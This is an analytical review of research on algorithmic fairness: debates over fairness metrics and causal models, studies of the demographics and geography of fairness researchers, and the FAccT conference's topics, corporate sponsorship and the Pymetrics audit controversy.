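To apply this to a loan, an analyst first draws a diagram of causes, with arrows that might run from race to neighbourhood, from neighbourhood to income, and from income to repayment. The analyst then changes the applicant's race in the model, works out how neighbourhood and income would have differed, and compares the resulting decision with the original. Some versions count only certain paths as discriminatory. An analyst might object to the effect of race through neighbourhood but accept its effect through the size of the loan requested.

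Analysts often cannot tell from observed data which arrows belong in the causal diagram, so they need a theory of how discrimination works. This gives lawyers, economists and social scientists a larger role than in earlier approaches. Benbouzid also sees a reversal of what supporters of machine learning had promised, which was that patterns would emerge from enough data. Here, experts have to describe the pattern before the calculation starts.

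Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann objected in 2020 to the step in which the analyst changes the applicant's race. According to Benbouzid, they argue that race and sex, unlike a drug, cannot be replaced with a placebo. Being Black in America partly consists of a history and a set of relations with other people, and little would remain to change without them. It is therefore unclear what it would mean for an applicant to be the same person in every respect except race.

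They proposed "constitutive diagrams", which would show the social relations that make up a category. An analyst would then ask which procedures are fair given how the category works, and how its meaning would change if those relations changed. Sociologists and legal theorists would help decide what "race" means in a dataset, as well as which variables matter. Benbouzid admits that the diagrams, the last step in his sequence, are too new to assess. He also notes that they keep a form of realism, since they treat social relations as existing before anyone draws them.

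### What European law would count as disparity

Legal scholars viewed the metrics differently. According to Benbouzid, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell concluded in 2021 from the case law of the European Court of Justice that "conditional demographic disparity" is the nearest statistical equivalent to the court's approach. This metric resembles demographic parity, which Hardt and colleagues had rejected, but compares groups within categories set by one or more other variables.

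Suppose a bank approves 80% of requests for small loans and 30% of requests for large ones, regardless of who applies. Of 100 men, 80 request small loans and 20 request large ones, so the bank approves 70. Of 100 women, 20 request small loans and 80 request large ones, so it approves 40. The overall gap is 30 percentage points, but an analyst who compares men and women requesting the same size of loan finds no gap.

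Whether the bank has a case to answer therefore depends on whether loan size is a legitimate reason for the difference. If the bank had steered women towards large loans, comparing within each size would hide the problem. European courts decide such questions case by case. Wachter and her colleagues call this "contextual equality", and so they oppose software that detects and corrects discrimination without considering how local judges interpret the law. They want an early-warning system that regularly produces standard statistical evidence, so that the people running a model can notice a problem and a judge can decide what it means.

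The legal argument partly fits Benbouzid's thesis because it gives judges a central role. But it relies on a group statistic, the kind of metric his sequence starts with. A simple comparison of rates can require as much interpretation as a causal diagram if someone has to justify the choice of categories.

### Trained judgement

Benbouzid describes the outcome with a term from the historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, who distinguish several ideals of objectivity. Under "mechanical objectivity", scientists try to keep themselves out of the result, for example by letting a camera record a specimen. Under "trained judgement", experts interpret what they see, as a radiologist does with an X-ray, using skills that other specialists share and can check.

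For the loan model, mechanical objectivity would mean basing decisions on the data alone and reporting the accuracy. A designer who exercised trained judgement would choose the outcome, the groups and the metric, and openly defend those choices as suited to this lender and these borrowers. Benbouzid calls the value underlying this second approach "reasonable partiality". In his view, fairness research paradoxically becomes more scientific as researchers stop claiming a neutral standpoint.

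The analogy with radiology is imperfect because a radiologist can often find out later whether the patient had a tumour, but no later event will show that a designer chose the right definition of fairness. Benbouzid's conclusion does not explain how anyone could tell reasonable partiality from ordinary partiality.

### How far the sequence holds

Benbouzid's steps did not happen in the order he gives. Dwork and colleagues wrote four and a half years before ProPublica published its findings, and they could not have been responding to a later dispute about gerrymandering. Benbouzid concedes in the caption to his diagram that it does not show the metrics in the order they appeared, but in the text he says that one can trace this movement through ten years of scientific debate. The sequence works better as a ranking of methods by how much they leave to human judgement than as a history.

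Testing experts in the 1970s had already discovered that fairness depends on values, without using causal diagrams or measures of similarity. Exhausting one kind of metric may be enough to push researchers towards interpretation.

Benbouzid's evidence is also limited because he relies on published texts, in which researchers explain how others ought to work. A paper that calls for sociologists to help choose a metric does not show that anyone consulted one, and his method does not indicate how many fairness researchers follow the debates he selects.

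More recent papers give his thesis mixed support. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) accepts that fairness metrics "encode moral and ethical judgments", much as he would expect. But one of the two main positions in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) is that fairness research should take society into account, which would hardly need arguing if the whole field had already turned in that direction.

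Some researchers are trying to make the choice of metric more routine. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) recognises that metrics conflict, and reports that an attempt to approximately satisfy two of them made predictions much less accurate. It proposes that academics tell developers which types of metric suit which general fields. Such guidance would spare developers much of the judgement that Benbouzid considers central, although its writers would still have to exercise some.

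Others have returned to the question of whether a metric measures what it should. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) examines three earlier metrics for systems that produce text or images. It traces their faults to designers who went from a broad goal, such as equitable treatment, straight to a formula without first defining unfairness precisely. Under this approach, people may still construct the definition, but once they agree on one, a metric can measure it correctly or incorrectly, so part of the realist's concern still applies.

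Narayanan goes further than any of these. He now argues that discrimination is too narrow a concept to cover the many harms that automated decisions cause. If he is right, even a carefully interpreted fairness metric may measure the wrong thing.

### Does correcting unfairness absorb criticism?

Benbouzid mentions a more radical proposal, published in 2022 by Jean-Marie John-Mathews, Dominique Cardon and Christine Balagué. Their analysis of the field is also less hopeful than his. They argue that developers can respond to criticism in a way that makes further criticism harder.

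The French sociologist Luc Boltanski distinguishes "reality" from the "world". Reality is the social order as institutions describe it, with categories such as sex, race and occupation. The world is everything that happens, much of which those categories miss. Critics of an unfair algorithm usually rely on reality, for example by comparing its results for women and men. Developers can respond by choosing a fairness metric and adjusting the model until the gap shrinks. Critics then reply that the categories are too crude, because an adjustment may help the most privileged women and leave others where they were.

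Some developers try to meet this second criticism with far more detailed data. John-Mathews and his colleagues compare two credit datasets. The older one, from Germany, describes 1,000 applicants with 20 variables, such as employment and credit history. The newer one, from an online lending platform, includes shopping orders, phone calls, movements and social media posts. Researchers found that phone and location data made lending fairer to poorer and less educated applicants.

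The improvement may make discrimination harder to prove. A model with thousands of such inputs forms its own groupings, which often correspond to nothing that people have a name for. A recruitment model might, for example, reject candidates who smile in interviews and shop impulsively. Rejected candidates would struggle to discover that they belonged to this group, let alone persuade a court that it deserved protection. The developers have answered the complaint about crude categories by removing the categories, on which proof of discrimination usually depends. Boltanski describes this kind of power as "complex domination", in which experts keep changing the test and critics therefore cannot challenge it effectively.

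John-Mathews and his colleagues still want to use categories. They suggest that users, ethicists and developers experiment with a model's inputs together, look for patterns in its decisions, name them and debate whether they are acceptable. They describe their approach as mainly speculative, and their examples show that absorption could happen, but not how often it does.

Their argument and Benbouzid's conflict less than they appear to, because they fit different methods. An applicant's lawyer can dispute an arrow in a causal diagram, or the choice of categories in conditional demographic disparity. A similarity measure learned by a neural network gives the lawyer nothing comparable to dispute, and Benbouzid quotes John-Mathews's doctoral thesis on this difficulty. The absorption argument is therefore strongest for models that learn their own groupings from behavioural data. It also has some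 force wherever developers treat a better score on a chosen metric as sufficient. Finding out how common that is would require watching what developers do when someone objects to the metric itself.

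## Who the researchers are

If choosing a fairness metric takes judgement, it matters who chooses it. Several studies compare researchers who write papers on AI and society with researchers elsewhere in computing. They find more women in the first group, and the studies that recorded where researchers work also find more of that group in North America and far fewer in Asia. The evidence that the group includes more Black and Hispanic researchers is much weaker.

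### Gender and ethnicity among machine-learning authors

In *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*, Yu Tao of the Stevens Institute of Technology and Kush Varshney of IBM Research tested whether people from groups underrepresented in computer science are more likely to study its effects on society. They had reason to expect this because earlier research had found that women in computing cared more than men about using it in areas such as medicine and education, and that women often entered new interdisciplinary fields without an established male hierarchy.

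On 19 September 2020 Tao and Varshney downloaded the records of all papers on arXiv, a website where many machine-learning researchers post their work. Authors had labelled 71,605 of the papers as machine learning, and 1,077 of these (1.5%) also as "computers and society". The second label covers fairness but also projects that use machine learning against poverty or disease, and it misses any fairness paper whose authors did not choose it.

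Tao and Varshney used names to estimate the gender and ethnicity of the papers' 103,094 authors. One program scored each first name from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be a man's. Another gave each name four scores, adding up to 1, for the categories Asian, Hispanic, Black and white. The table gives the average scores.

| | No papers on society | Both kinds of paper | Only papers on society |
|---|---|---|---|
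| Number of authors | 99,460 | 1,730 | 1,904 |
| Male | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.726 |
| Asian | 0.370 | 0.367 | 0.266 |
| Hispanic | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.097 |
| Black | 0.057 | 0.055 | 0.071 |
| White | 0.497 | 0.504 | 0.566 |

If the scores are accurate, about 21% of the first group are women, compared with 27% of the third. The ethnic differences that Tao and Varshney emphasise are smaller. The Black score rises by 1.4 percentage points and the Hispanic score by 2. Among the 1,904 authors in the third group, that amounts to roughly 27 more Black and 38 more Hispanic authors than there would be at the first group's rates. Both trends are statistically significant, but significance tests account only for chance, not for errors in how the software classifies names.

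The rise also comes entirely from the third group. Authors who had written both kinds of paper had slightly lower Black and Hispanic scores than those who had never written about society. Since an author needs at least two papers to be in the "both" group, the third group probably includes many people who wrote only one machine-learning paper, perhaps while working mainly in law, education or medicine. The result may therefore reflect who joins from other fields more than what machine-learning researchers choose to study.

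### Whether country of work explains the pattern

Tao and Varshney count white and Asian people as overrepresented in machine learning, so they expected both groups' scores to fall. The Asian score fell, but the white score rose by 6.9 points, about five times as much as the Black score. They reply that the white score rose more among women (from 0.433 to 0.551) than among men (from 0.528 to 0.583), but their hypothesis does not predict the rise among men.

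The country where researchers work could be a simpler explanation. If few people in China write about AI and society, the Asian score will be lower in the third group, and the other scores must be higher because the four add up to 1. Leaving out the Asian score and recalculating the rest removes this effect. The Black share then rises from 9.0% to 9.7% and the Hispanic share from 12.2% to 13.2%, while the white share falls from 79% to 77%. These changes fit the hypothesis, but they are tiny.

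Even the remaining rise could come from the software, which was trained on US census surnames and Florida voter records. Many Black Americans have surnames common among white people in Britain and the United States, so more authors from English-speaking countries could raise the Black score even if none of them were Black. Tao and Varshney themselves warn that the software confuses Hispanic people with white southern Europeans.

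*Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse* (Acuna and Liang, 2021) compared 381 papers from two AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, with 14,179 papers from ten leading computer-science conferences between 2018 and 2020. The United States accounted for 74% of authorships at the ethics conferences and 42% at the computer-science conferences. China accounted for 19% of authorships at the computer-science conferences but only eight authorships in total at the ethics conferences.

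Acuna and Liang also estimated ethnicity from names, using different software. White authors made up 52% of authors at the ethics conferences and 37% at the others. Black authors made up 3.4% and 2.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results are what one would expect if authors' countries explain most of the ethnic pattern. Confirming this would require comparing authors within a single country, which neither study did.

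The evidence for a gender difference is stronger. Tao and Varshney found a lower male score in the third group within every ethnic category, by 4 points among Asian names, 8 among white names and 10 or 11 among Black and Hispanic names. Acuna and Liang estimated that men made up 68% of authors at the ethics conferences and 79% at the others.

For *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, Tint (2026) searched an archive of papers on language technology for 15 topics and took the 50 authors the search engine ranked highest for each. He looked up the pronouns in their biographies and where they worked, rather than guessing from names. Women made up 34% of the 150 authors under "bias", "fairness" and "ethics", but 18% of the 600 under topics such as machine translation. Asian institutions employed 10% of the fairness authors and 27% of the rest. The top-ranked authors are not a random sample,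 but the results agree with the other two studies on gender and with Acuna and Liang on geography.

The larger share of women in fairness research may partly reflect barriers to women in the rest of computing. Tint suggests that these barriers push women out of other topics, but also that fairness groups may be more welcoming and that students follow role models.

*Social identity, AI ethics, and topic selection* (Lin, 2024) supports more of Tao and Varshney's claim. Using 5.4 million computer-science publications, Lin found that women and members of racial minorities were more likely to write about the ethics of algorithms. White men tended to do so only as their academic impact grew, possibly because some wait until their reputation is secure before taking up a subject their peers may value less.

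### Where the authors and the people they study live

The United States is most dominant in general research on fairness metrics and methods. Shrestha and colleagues found that 58.3% of these papers had a first author in the United States, compared with 8.8% in the United Kingdom and 1.3% in China. China's share was about 17% in research on language models and on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products.

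Research on fairness in health is less concentrated, with 45.2% of papers having a first author from the United States, but it still comes mostly from rich countries. Shrestha and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 82.2% of authors on fairness in health AI worked in high-income countries. Their own search relied mainly on English-language databases, so it probably overstates the imbalance, but they doubt that a wider search would reverse it.

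A recent count seems to contradict this picture. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* tracked papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences, including FAccT and AIES. In 2024 the United States led with 788 papers to China's 322, but in 2025 China led with 812 to 394. However, the category is much broader than fairness. Of the 1,521 papers in 2025, 641 concerned security and safety and 462 concerned fairness and bias, with some papers in more than one group. The report does not divide each country's papers by subject. It would be odd for American output to halve while the total rose by 19%, so a change in how the index assigned papers to countries may explain part of the reversal.

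The people studied in this research also come mostly from Western countries. Psychologists use "WEIRD" for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, who are a minority of humanity but most of the subjects in published studies. For *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues read all 416 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 and found 128 with data on people whose country they could identify. In 84% of those papers, everyone studied came from Western countries, and in 63% everyone came from the United States. The Western-only figure for CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, was 76%.

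Much of this comes from reusing old datasets. Of the 128 papers, 90 relied only on existing data, most often a dataset on American incomes (23 papers), the COMPAS records of defendants in Florida (21) or a set of German credit records (13). A researcher in Delhi has good reason to use the Florida records too, because earlier methods were tested on them and a new one can then be compared. Researchers who ran their own interviews or surveys more often studied local people.

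Septiandri and colleagues also looked at who wrote the 128 papers. These researchers worked in only 20 countries, and three-quarters of the papers had authors in just one country. The 32 papers with authors in several countries did not study significantly less WEIRD populations, but 32 papers are too few to rule out a difference. Making teams more international may do little to change whom the research describes while researchers test methods on the same few datasets.

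*Blooming in Muddy Waters* (Tafesse, Young and colleagues, 2023) examines the obstacles that Black, Indigenous and other scholars of colour face at AI ethics conferences. Tafesse spent a year on the project, which covered three major conferences, and concluded that these scholars had done much to set the field's research agenda but remained underrepresented among conference participants.

### Insiders and outsiders

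The people a field is mainly about can thus be marginal in its institutions. Tao and Varshney describe this with a distinction between insiders, who belong to the group under study, and outsiders, who do not. The American sociologist Robert Merton examined this distinction in 1972. In the strong version of what he called the insider doctrine, outsiders cannot reach the same findings as insiders even when they study the same problem. In the weaker version, insiders have an advantage because they know which questions are worth asking. For instance, someone whose family could not get a mortgage because of where they lived might ask questions about a lending model that would not occur to its designers. Merton himself thought insiders and outsiders could learn from each other.

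"Outsider" can also mean a member of a group that has historically had little place in a profession. Women received 37% of American bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1984, but 20% in 2006. A Black woman who studies discrimination by algorithms may therefore be an outsider in her profession while knowing her subject from experience. Tao and Varshney predict conflict over whether that experience counts as evidence. Colleagues who think science should be neutral may dismiss it as politics, while she may think they are overlooking what she knows.

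They acknowledge that nobody is simply an insider or an outsider. They cite Griffith, a single mother who studied the work mothers do for their children's schooling. She and her collaborator, also a single mother, started as insiders. They became outsiders when they chose to study only mothers in two-parent families, because schools treated those families as normal.

The distinction is useful for understanding disputes, but the authorship data do not directly support it. Readers cannot tell from a name whether an author has suffered discrimination, or whether that experience influenced a paper.

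### Boundary work and the two predictions

Sociologists call arguments over whether a kind of research is really science "boundary work", a term Thomas Gieryn introduced in 1983. These arguments affect money and jobs as well as definitions. Tao and Varshney give the example of nanotechnology, whose early members defined the field broadly. Entrepreneurs and university scientists joined to share in its prestige and funding. The early members then feared for the field's identity and their share of the resources, so they narrowed the definition and policed membership.

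Tao and Varshney described two possible futures for machine learning. In one, expulsion, mainstream researchers cut their ties with research on society. In the other, expansion, machine learning grows to include that research and accepts knowledge from lived experience. They thought expansion more likely in the long run, partly because the field needs to attract new people, but they expected resistance.

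They illustrate the conflict with a dispute from June 2020 over software that sharpens blurred photographs. Users found that it often gave Black, Hispanic and Asian people white-looking faces. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that the system did this because it had learned mainly from pictures of white people. He said the same system, trained on photographs from Senegal, would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on ethical AI, replied: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She asked him to listen to people from marginalised groups, including the many scholars who had written about the problem.

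Tao and Varshney see Gebru's reply as an attempt at expansion and LeCun's position as a defence of the existing boundary. They add that Gebru's job at Google ended that December after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. They describe this as a dismissal and regard it as a case of expulsion. By their account, her managers objected that the paper took a decolonial perspective and left out technical ways to reduce bias.

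The Google dispute fits the theory better than the Twitter exchange. LeCun was explaining why one system failed, and he did not mention lived experience. Tao and Varshney also note that Gebru had herself co-written a paper warning that models can reproduce the biases in their data. The theory allows for both expansion and expulsion, so almost any quarrel about the field's limits would seem to confirm it.

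### More social topics, fewer social scientists

One way to test the predictions is to see who writes about society in the general AI literature. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, analysed 101,919 papers posted on arXiv between 2014 and 2024. They assigned each author to one or two broad areas based on the subjects of the author's earlier publications. They also trained a program on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to recognise sentences about ethical values or social problems.

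Teams that included someone from the social sciences or humanities, but nobody from medicine or the natural sciences, wrote the most about society. On average, 20.9% of the sentences the program examined in their papers were about society, compared with 7.8% for teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers. A social issue was the main question in 35% of these mixed teams' papers, compared with 8% of papers by the computing and engineering teams.

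Teams made up only of computer scientists wrote 49.0% of all the social sentences in 2014 and 71.2% in 2024. Over the same period, the share from teams with a social scientist or humanities scholar fell from 25.7% to 3.8%.

This can happen even while social scientists write more papers on these topics. The invented figures below show how.

| | Early year: all papers | Papers on a social question | Later year: all papers | Papers on a social question |
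|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists only | 75 | 6 | 750 | 90 |
| Teams with a social scientist | 15 | 6 | 50 | 20 |
| Other mixed teams | 10 | 2 | 200 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 14 | 1,000 | 150 |

In this example, teams with a social scientist more than triple their output on social questions, from 6 papers to 20, and 40% of their papers still address such questions. But their share of all papers on social questions drops from 43% to 13%, because the rest of the field has grown much faster. Computer scientists also slightly increase the share of their own papers that address a social question, from 8% to 12%, and because there are so many of them, they produce most of the new work on these questions.

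In the real data, as in the example, computer-science-only teams kept a stable share of all papers, while the share from teams with a social scientist shrank. The computer-science-only teams' share of social sentences grew even though their share of papers didn't, so their papers became more social relative to everyone else's.

Markus and colleagues suggest that conferences may have encouraged the change by asking authors to discuss the social impact of their work, or that computer scientists moved on to practical applications as their methods improved. Some authors may also be computational social scientists whose publication records make them look like computer scientists, so the fall in social-science expertise may be smaller than it appears.

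The measurement is also crude. The program classifies both a remark that hate-speech detectors are unreliable and a detailed argument about justice as social content. Abstracts were missing for 86% of the papers, so many results depend on introductions and conclusions. Social scientists who publish in law reviews or sociology journals would not appear.

Specialised conferences had a wider mix of disciplines, at least at first. Acuna and Liang assigned each author the field they had published most in over the previous ten years, and found that the range of fields at FAccT and AIES grew between 2018 and 2020. Even so, computer science and AI accounted for 70% of the total, and economics, psychology and sociology for about 1% each.

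### Expulsion or expansion since 2021

Later evidence supports expansion, but in a narrower form than Tao and Varshney described. The six conferences that Stanford HAI tracks published 329 responsible-AI papers in 2019 and 1,521 in 2025. At the four general conferences among them, these papers made up about 8% of the total in 2025, a share that has stayed roughly level since 2019. Mainstream machine learning therefore publishes more on the subject each year, but roughly in step with the growth of its conferences.

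The part of the prediction about lived experience has much less support. Nobody appears to have counted how many papers draw on it. The share of teams with social scientists has fallen, which suggests that the general literature has taken up social topics more readily than the methods of other disciplines. NeurIPS (2025) introduced a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a technical result, but the track accepted only 40 of nearly 700 submissions and is open to arguments on any subject in machine learning.

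FAccT has accepted more research that uses other methods. The programme chairs of FAccT (2026) received a record 985 submissions, up from 812 the year before, and accepted 325. This growth is compatible with a mild separation, in which critical work thrives at its own conference but most machine-learning researchers never publish there. In Acuna and Liang's data, a quarter of the authors at the ethics conferences also published at the big computer-science conferences, but fewer than 1% of computer-science authors published at the ethics ones. The data end in 2020, so they don't show whether the overlap has since grown or shrunk.

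## What the main conference publishes and who influences it

FAccT's organisers invite work from many disciplines, but most of the conference's early papers came from technical fields and dealt with fairness. Laufer and colleagues found this by labelling all 224 papers from 2018 to 2021, and also surveyed people connected with the conference. Other researchers have examined how far the papers engage with people harmed by AI, and whether technology companies influence the conference through money, committee seats or access to data.

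### Topics and values in the first four years

Laufer and colleagues, who could give a paper more than one label, found that 69% of the papers concerned fairness, 26% transparency, 26% accountability and 17% long-term impact. They classed 61% as science or engineering and 30% as humanities, social science or arts. About 10% were on law.

Most authors who wrote about fairness compared outcomes between groups, as in the loan example. Few studied fair procedure, such as whether a refused applicant can challenge the decision. Authors who wrote about accountability mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards, and said little about how governments could make companies comply.

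Two automated analyses gave similar results. In one, a program sorted the papers' vocabulary into 22 sets of words that tend to occur together. Four sets were about fairness; one of these included "optimal" and "cost", another "parity" and "protected". Fairness and machine learning dominated the proceedings every year, although the share of law, social science and ethics grew. In the other analysis, a program searched for clusters of papers that cite one another heavily. Papers on fairness and machine learning together formed one of the largest clusters. Researchers at FAccT who wrote about fairness therefore mostly meant the fairness of machine learning, even though the conference's stated subject is "socio-technical systems" in general.

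A third automated count, of moral vocabulary, is less reliable. Laufer and colleagues used a dictionary that assigns words to five moral concerns, including fairness, care and loyalty. Just over half of the 48,473 matches were for fairness, and 19% were for loyalty. The team discounted the loyalty figure because the most frequent "loyalty" words were "group" and "community", which in a fairness paper usually refer to the people a metric compares.

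### What sixty survey replies can establish

Laufer and colleagues emailed 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 of them (6.5%) replied. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents gave the conference an average of 3.95 for exposing its members to ideas from other disciplines, and 3.11 for how reviewers' varied backgrounds had affected the quality of peer review. They rated research on algorithms highly for intellectual merit but ranked it below three of the other four topics for its effect on society and its priority for the future.

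The written answers describe a divided community. One respondent saw a split between people who value incremental progress and people who think only revolutionary change counts. Another had heard speakers talk about engineers with "true disdain". Several complained that authors keep improving technologies without questioning whether anyone should use them. Some wanted specialists to review papers from their own field, but one respondent objected that this would create silos.

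Of the 54 people who described their politics, 36 (67%) chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". The rest wrote their own label, most often "socialist". The respondents selected themselves, and the 36 who chose "liberal" are only 4% of the 918 people contacted. In a random sample of 54, the absence of conservatives and libertarians would suggest that they made up at most about 5% of everyone contacted. Here, people who felt out of place at FAccT may have ignored the email or been especially keen to answer it, and the replies don't show which.

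The survey can therefore show that a complaint exists, but not how many people share it. The difference between the two ratings is somewhat more informative than either rating alone, because mostly the same people gave both. But people whose papers FAccT had rejected would have judged peer review differently, and the mailing list did not cover them as a group.

Laufer and colleagues were also studying their own conference. Three of the five had sustained involvement in its research, and all five described their politics as liberal, progressive or left-wing. They generally thought well of FAccT, but began the study because they felt it lacked diversity in topics, backgrounds and politics. Their familiarity with the field helped them recruit respondents and understand the papers, but it could also have influenced which complaints they treated as major themes. This is less of a concern for the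 topic counts, because the proceedings are public and an outsider can check them by relabelling the papers.

### How far papers engage with affected people

One criticism in the survey was that FAccT researchers fail to address the real problems of the communities that AI affects. Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, examined this in 535 papers from FAccT and AIES between 2018 and 2021, of which they analysed 526. They read each paper's abstract, introduction and closing sections, and scored it on three points:

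- whether it deals with a concrete use of AI or with people's lived experience
- how far it addresses groups that AI harms or threatens
- whether it names those groups

A paper that compares error rates for "Group A" and "Group B" would score low on all three, while a study of how a particular lender's software treats Black applicants would score much higher. Birhane and colleagues concluded that most authors had commendable goals, but that their consideration of harm to marginalised groups "remained shallow". They argue that treating fairness abstractly suits people whom AI systems do not harm, because it lets them overlook the individuals behind the data.

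Two people independently scored 91% of the papers and agreed closely (0.91 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so the team applied its scheme consistently. But a low score isn't necessarily a fault. For example, a proof that two metrics conflict applies to any pair of groups, so its author has little reason to name specific groups. The scheme also reflects the team's own position, since the same paper argues that research on power and oppression is the most promising kind of AI ethics.

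*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides more recent figures. It used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts, and identified 4,226 on AI ethics, a category that included fairness and privacy. Of these, 69% relied on automated metrics, 10% drew on data from participants, and 5% studied systems in actual use. Only about a third of the ethics papers appeared at FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, so these percentages describe the wider literature better than FAccT itself.

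Silva also found 254 papers that focused on race. Of these, 137 referred only to "racial or ethnic minorities", while 77 named Black or African-diaspora communities. FAccT, AIES and EAAMO published 55% of the 254, but only 2.5% of all the papers in the study. Birhane and colleagues found engagement with racial harm shallow, but it is much more common at these conferences than elsewhere in AI research.

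### The hiring audit and "manufactured consensus"

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, attribute the neglect of affected people partly to the influence of technology companies. This influence, which they call "manufactured consensus", works through the conference's reputation; they don't claim that sponsors tell researchers what to write. FAccT publishes company-funded studies and critical research in the same proceedings, after the same peer review, so outsiders give both the same authority. A company can then cite its paper as proof that its product is fair. Critics of the industry who review for the conference, publish there or help organise it also lend that paper credibility, even if they would never have endorsed it.

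Their main example is a 2021 FAccT paper by Christo Wilson and colleagues on Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants. Applicants perform tasks similar to IQ questions, and a model scores how closely their results resemble those of an employer's successful workers. Wilson's team at Northeastern University found that the software met the 80% rule, which American employment guidelines apply to selection rates.

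Pymetrics had funded the Northeastern team and set the criteria for the audit. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive, and Wilson sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. The published version disclosed the funding and the limits on the audit. But the reviewers may not have known who had paid, because they did not see the authors' names and the conference did not yet require full funding disclosures at the review stage. Young and colleagues also object that the auditors adopted the company's definition of fairness without challenging it. In their view, software that passes such a test can help an employer defend itself against discrimination claims.

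Pymetrics advertised its product as "independently audited" on a company page dated May 2020, before the 2021 FAccT conference. Young and colleagues cite this page and treat the advertising as a consequence of publication at FAccT. The page shows that Pymetrics saw commercial value in an outside audit, but not that FAccT's approval added to that value.

The broader argument relies on evidence from medicine. Young and colleagues cite reviews which found that company-funded drug trials were more likely to publish results that favoured the sponsor. The trials' methods could be rigorous, because the bias came from which results the researchers published and how they interpreted them. The tobacco industry also funded research on subjects such as heredity and cancer, which didn't threaten sales and drew attention away from smoking.

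Comparable evidence for computing is scarce. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that previous studies of sponsored conferences come mainly from medicine and public health, and are mostly qualitative or limited to particular sponsors. A good test at FAccT would compare the conclusions of company-funded and independent papers about similar products. Young and colleagues instead describe one case in detail, and disclose a social relationship with the founder of a Pymetrics competitor. Their mechanism is plausible, but one case is not enough to tell how often it operates.

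### Why the conference accepts companies and their money

The Pymetrics audit also illustrates the main argument for working with industry. The company gave the researchers its source code and details of its model, which outsiders could not normally see. Researchers also value ties to companies because an employee can change a product that affects millions of people, whereas an academic can usually only recommend a change. One respondent to Laufer and colleagues hoped that FAccT would find a way for industry to "meaningfully contribute", since many good researchers work there.

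Companies often attach conditions to the access they give researchers. Young and colleagues point out that researchers may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see how a company works, and then cannot publish everything they learn. Readers of the resulting paper cannot tell what was left out.

Sponsorship is a separate problem, and FAccT's executive committee asked two of the conference's senior members to review it. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) report in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* that sponsors gave $365,000 in 2022, 71% of it from companies and the rest from foundations. DeepMind, Sony AI, Amazon and the foundation Luminate paid $75,000 each. Sponsorship covered nearly half of the conference's $786,500 in costs. Registration fees brought in $187,000, slightly less than the $190,000 the conference spent on travel support and accessibility grants.

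Barocas and Hildebrandt give several reasons for accepting company money. It keeps fees low for students, civil society groups and scholars from poorer countries. Sponsors may pay closer attention to the research, and their practical experience may improve it. The money also works like a tax on businesses that contribute to the problems under discussion. Foundations are not fully independent either, because many of them depend on industrial fortunes and invest in the same technology companies. If FAccT sought more money from foundations, it would also compete with civil society groups that have fewer other sources of funding.

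But they warn that sponsors can influence which questions researchers ask, gain legitimacy from the association and get an advantage in recruiting. A conference that depends on sponsors may also struggle to refuse their demands, and the people who vote on sponsors may have conflicts of interest. In 2023, 18 of the 72 steering committee members had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences, seven of them to Microsoft. Barocas himself worked for Microsoft Research, and the review states that he had a conflict.

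In 2022 the committee rejected Google and Meta as sponsors but accepted DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google. Barocas and Hildebrandt suspect that the committee may turn away only companies that have recently attracted public controversy. They doubt that detailed criteria would help, and most of their 22 recommendations concern procedure. For example, they recommend that no sponsor provide more than 20% of the sponsorship money and that committee members not vote on a company that employs or funds them.

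Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, sponsors pay between $10,000 and $75,000 into a common fund in return for publicity and free registrations. Those who pay $30,000 or more can also see the contact details of attendees who agree to share them. Sponsors have no say over papers, speakers or committees. If two members of the steering committee object to a sponsor, the whole committee votes. The policy states that accepting money does not imply endorsement, a disclaimer that Barocas and Hildebrandt recommended. They also wanted the conference to publish online how much each sponsor gave, but the organisers instead present the budget at the conference's town hall meeting and share the final figures in its Slack workspace.

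These rules would not have prevented the Pymetrics problem, because they cover sponsorship of the conference, not of research. Since 2022, authors have had to disclose their funding in more detail. Young and colleagues welcome this but consider it insufficient, since a reader who learns of a conflict still has to guess its effect. Many researchers also cannot trace their own funding, because departments pool money from several sources. Young and colleagues propose a funding registry for all computing research, open debates at the conference, and a much larger role for activists.

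### What members think about industry money

At the 2025 town hall in Athens, a participant criticised FAccT's relationship with corporate funding and received a standing ovation. But an online poll that summer, conducted for *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026), found no consensus on how much corporate money or presence was appropriate. In the poll, 128 people voted on 59 statements about the conference, most of them written by participants.

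Most voters still wanted the financial support that sponsors' money pays for. When one statement proposed reducing FAccT's reliance on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees, 3% agreed, 72% disagreed and the rest passed. Voters could consistently dislike corporate sponsors and want travel grants, but they would need to find another source of money.

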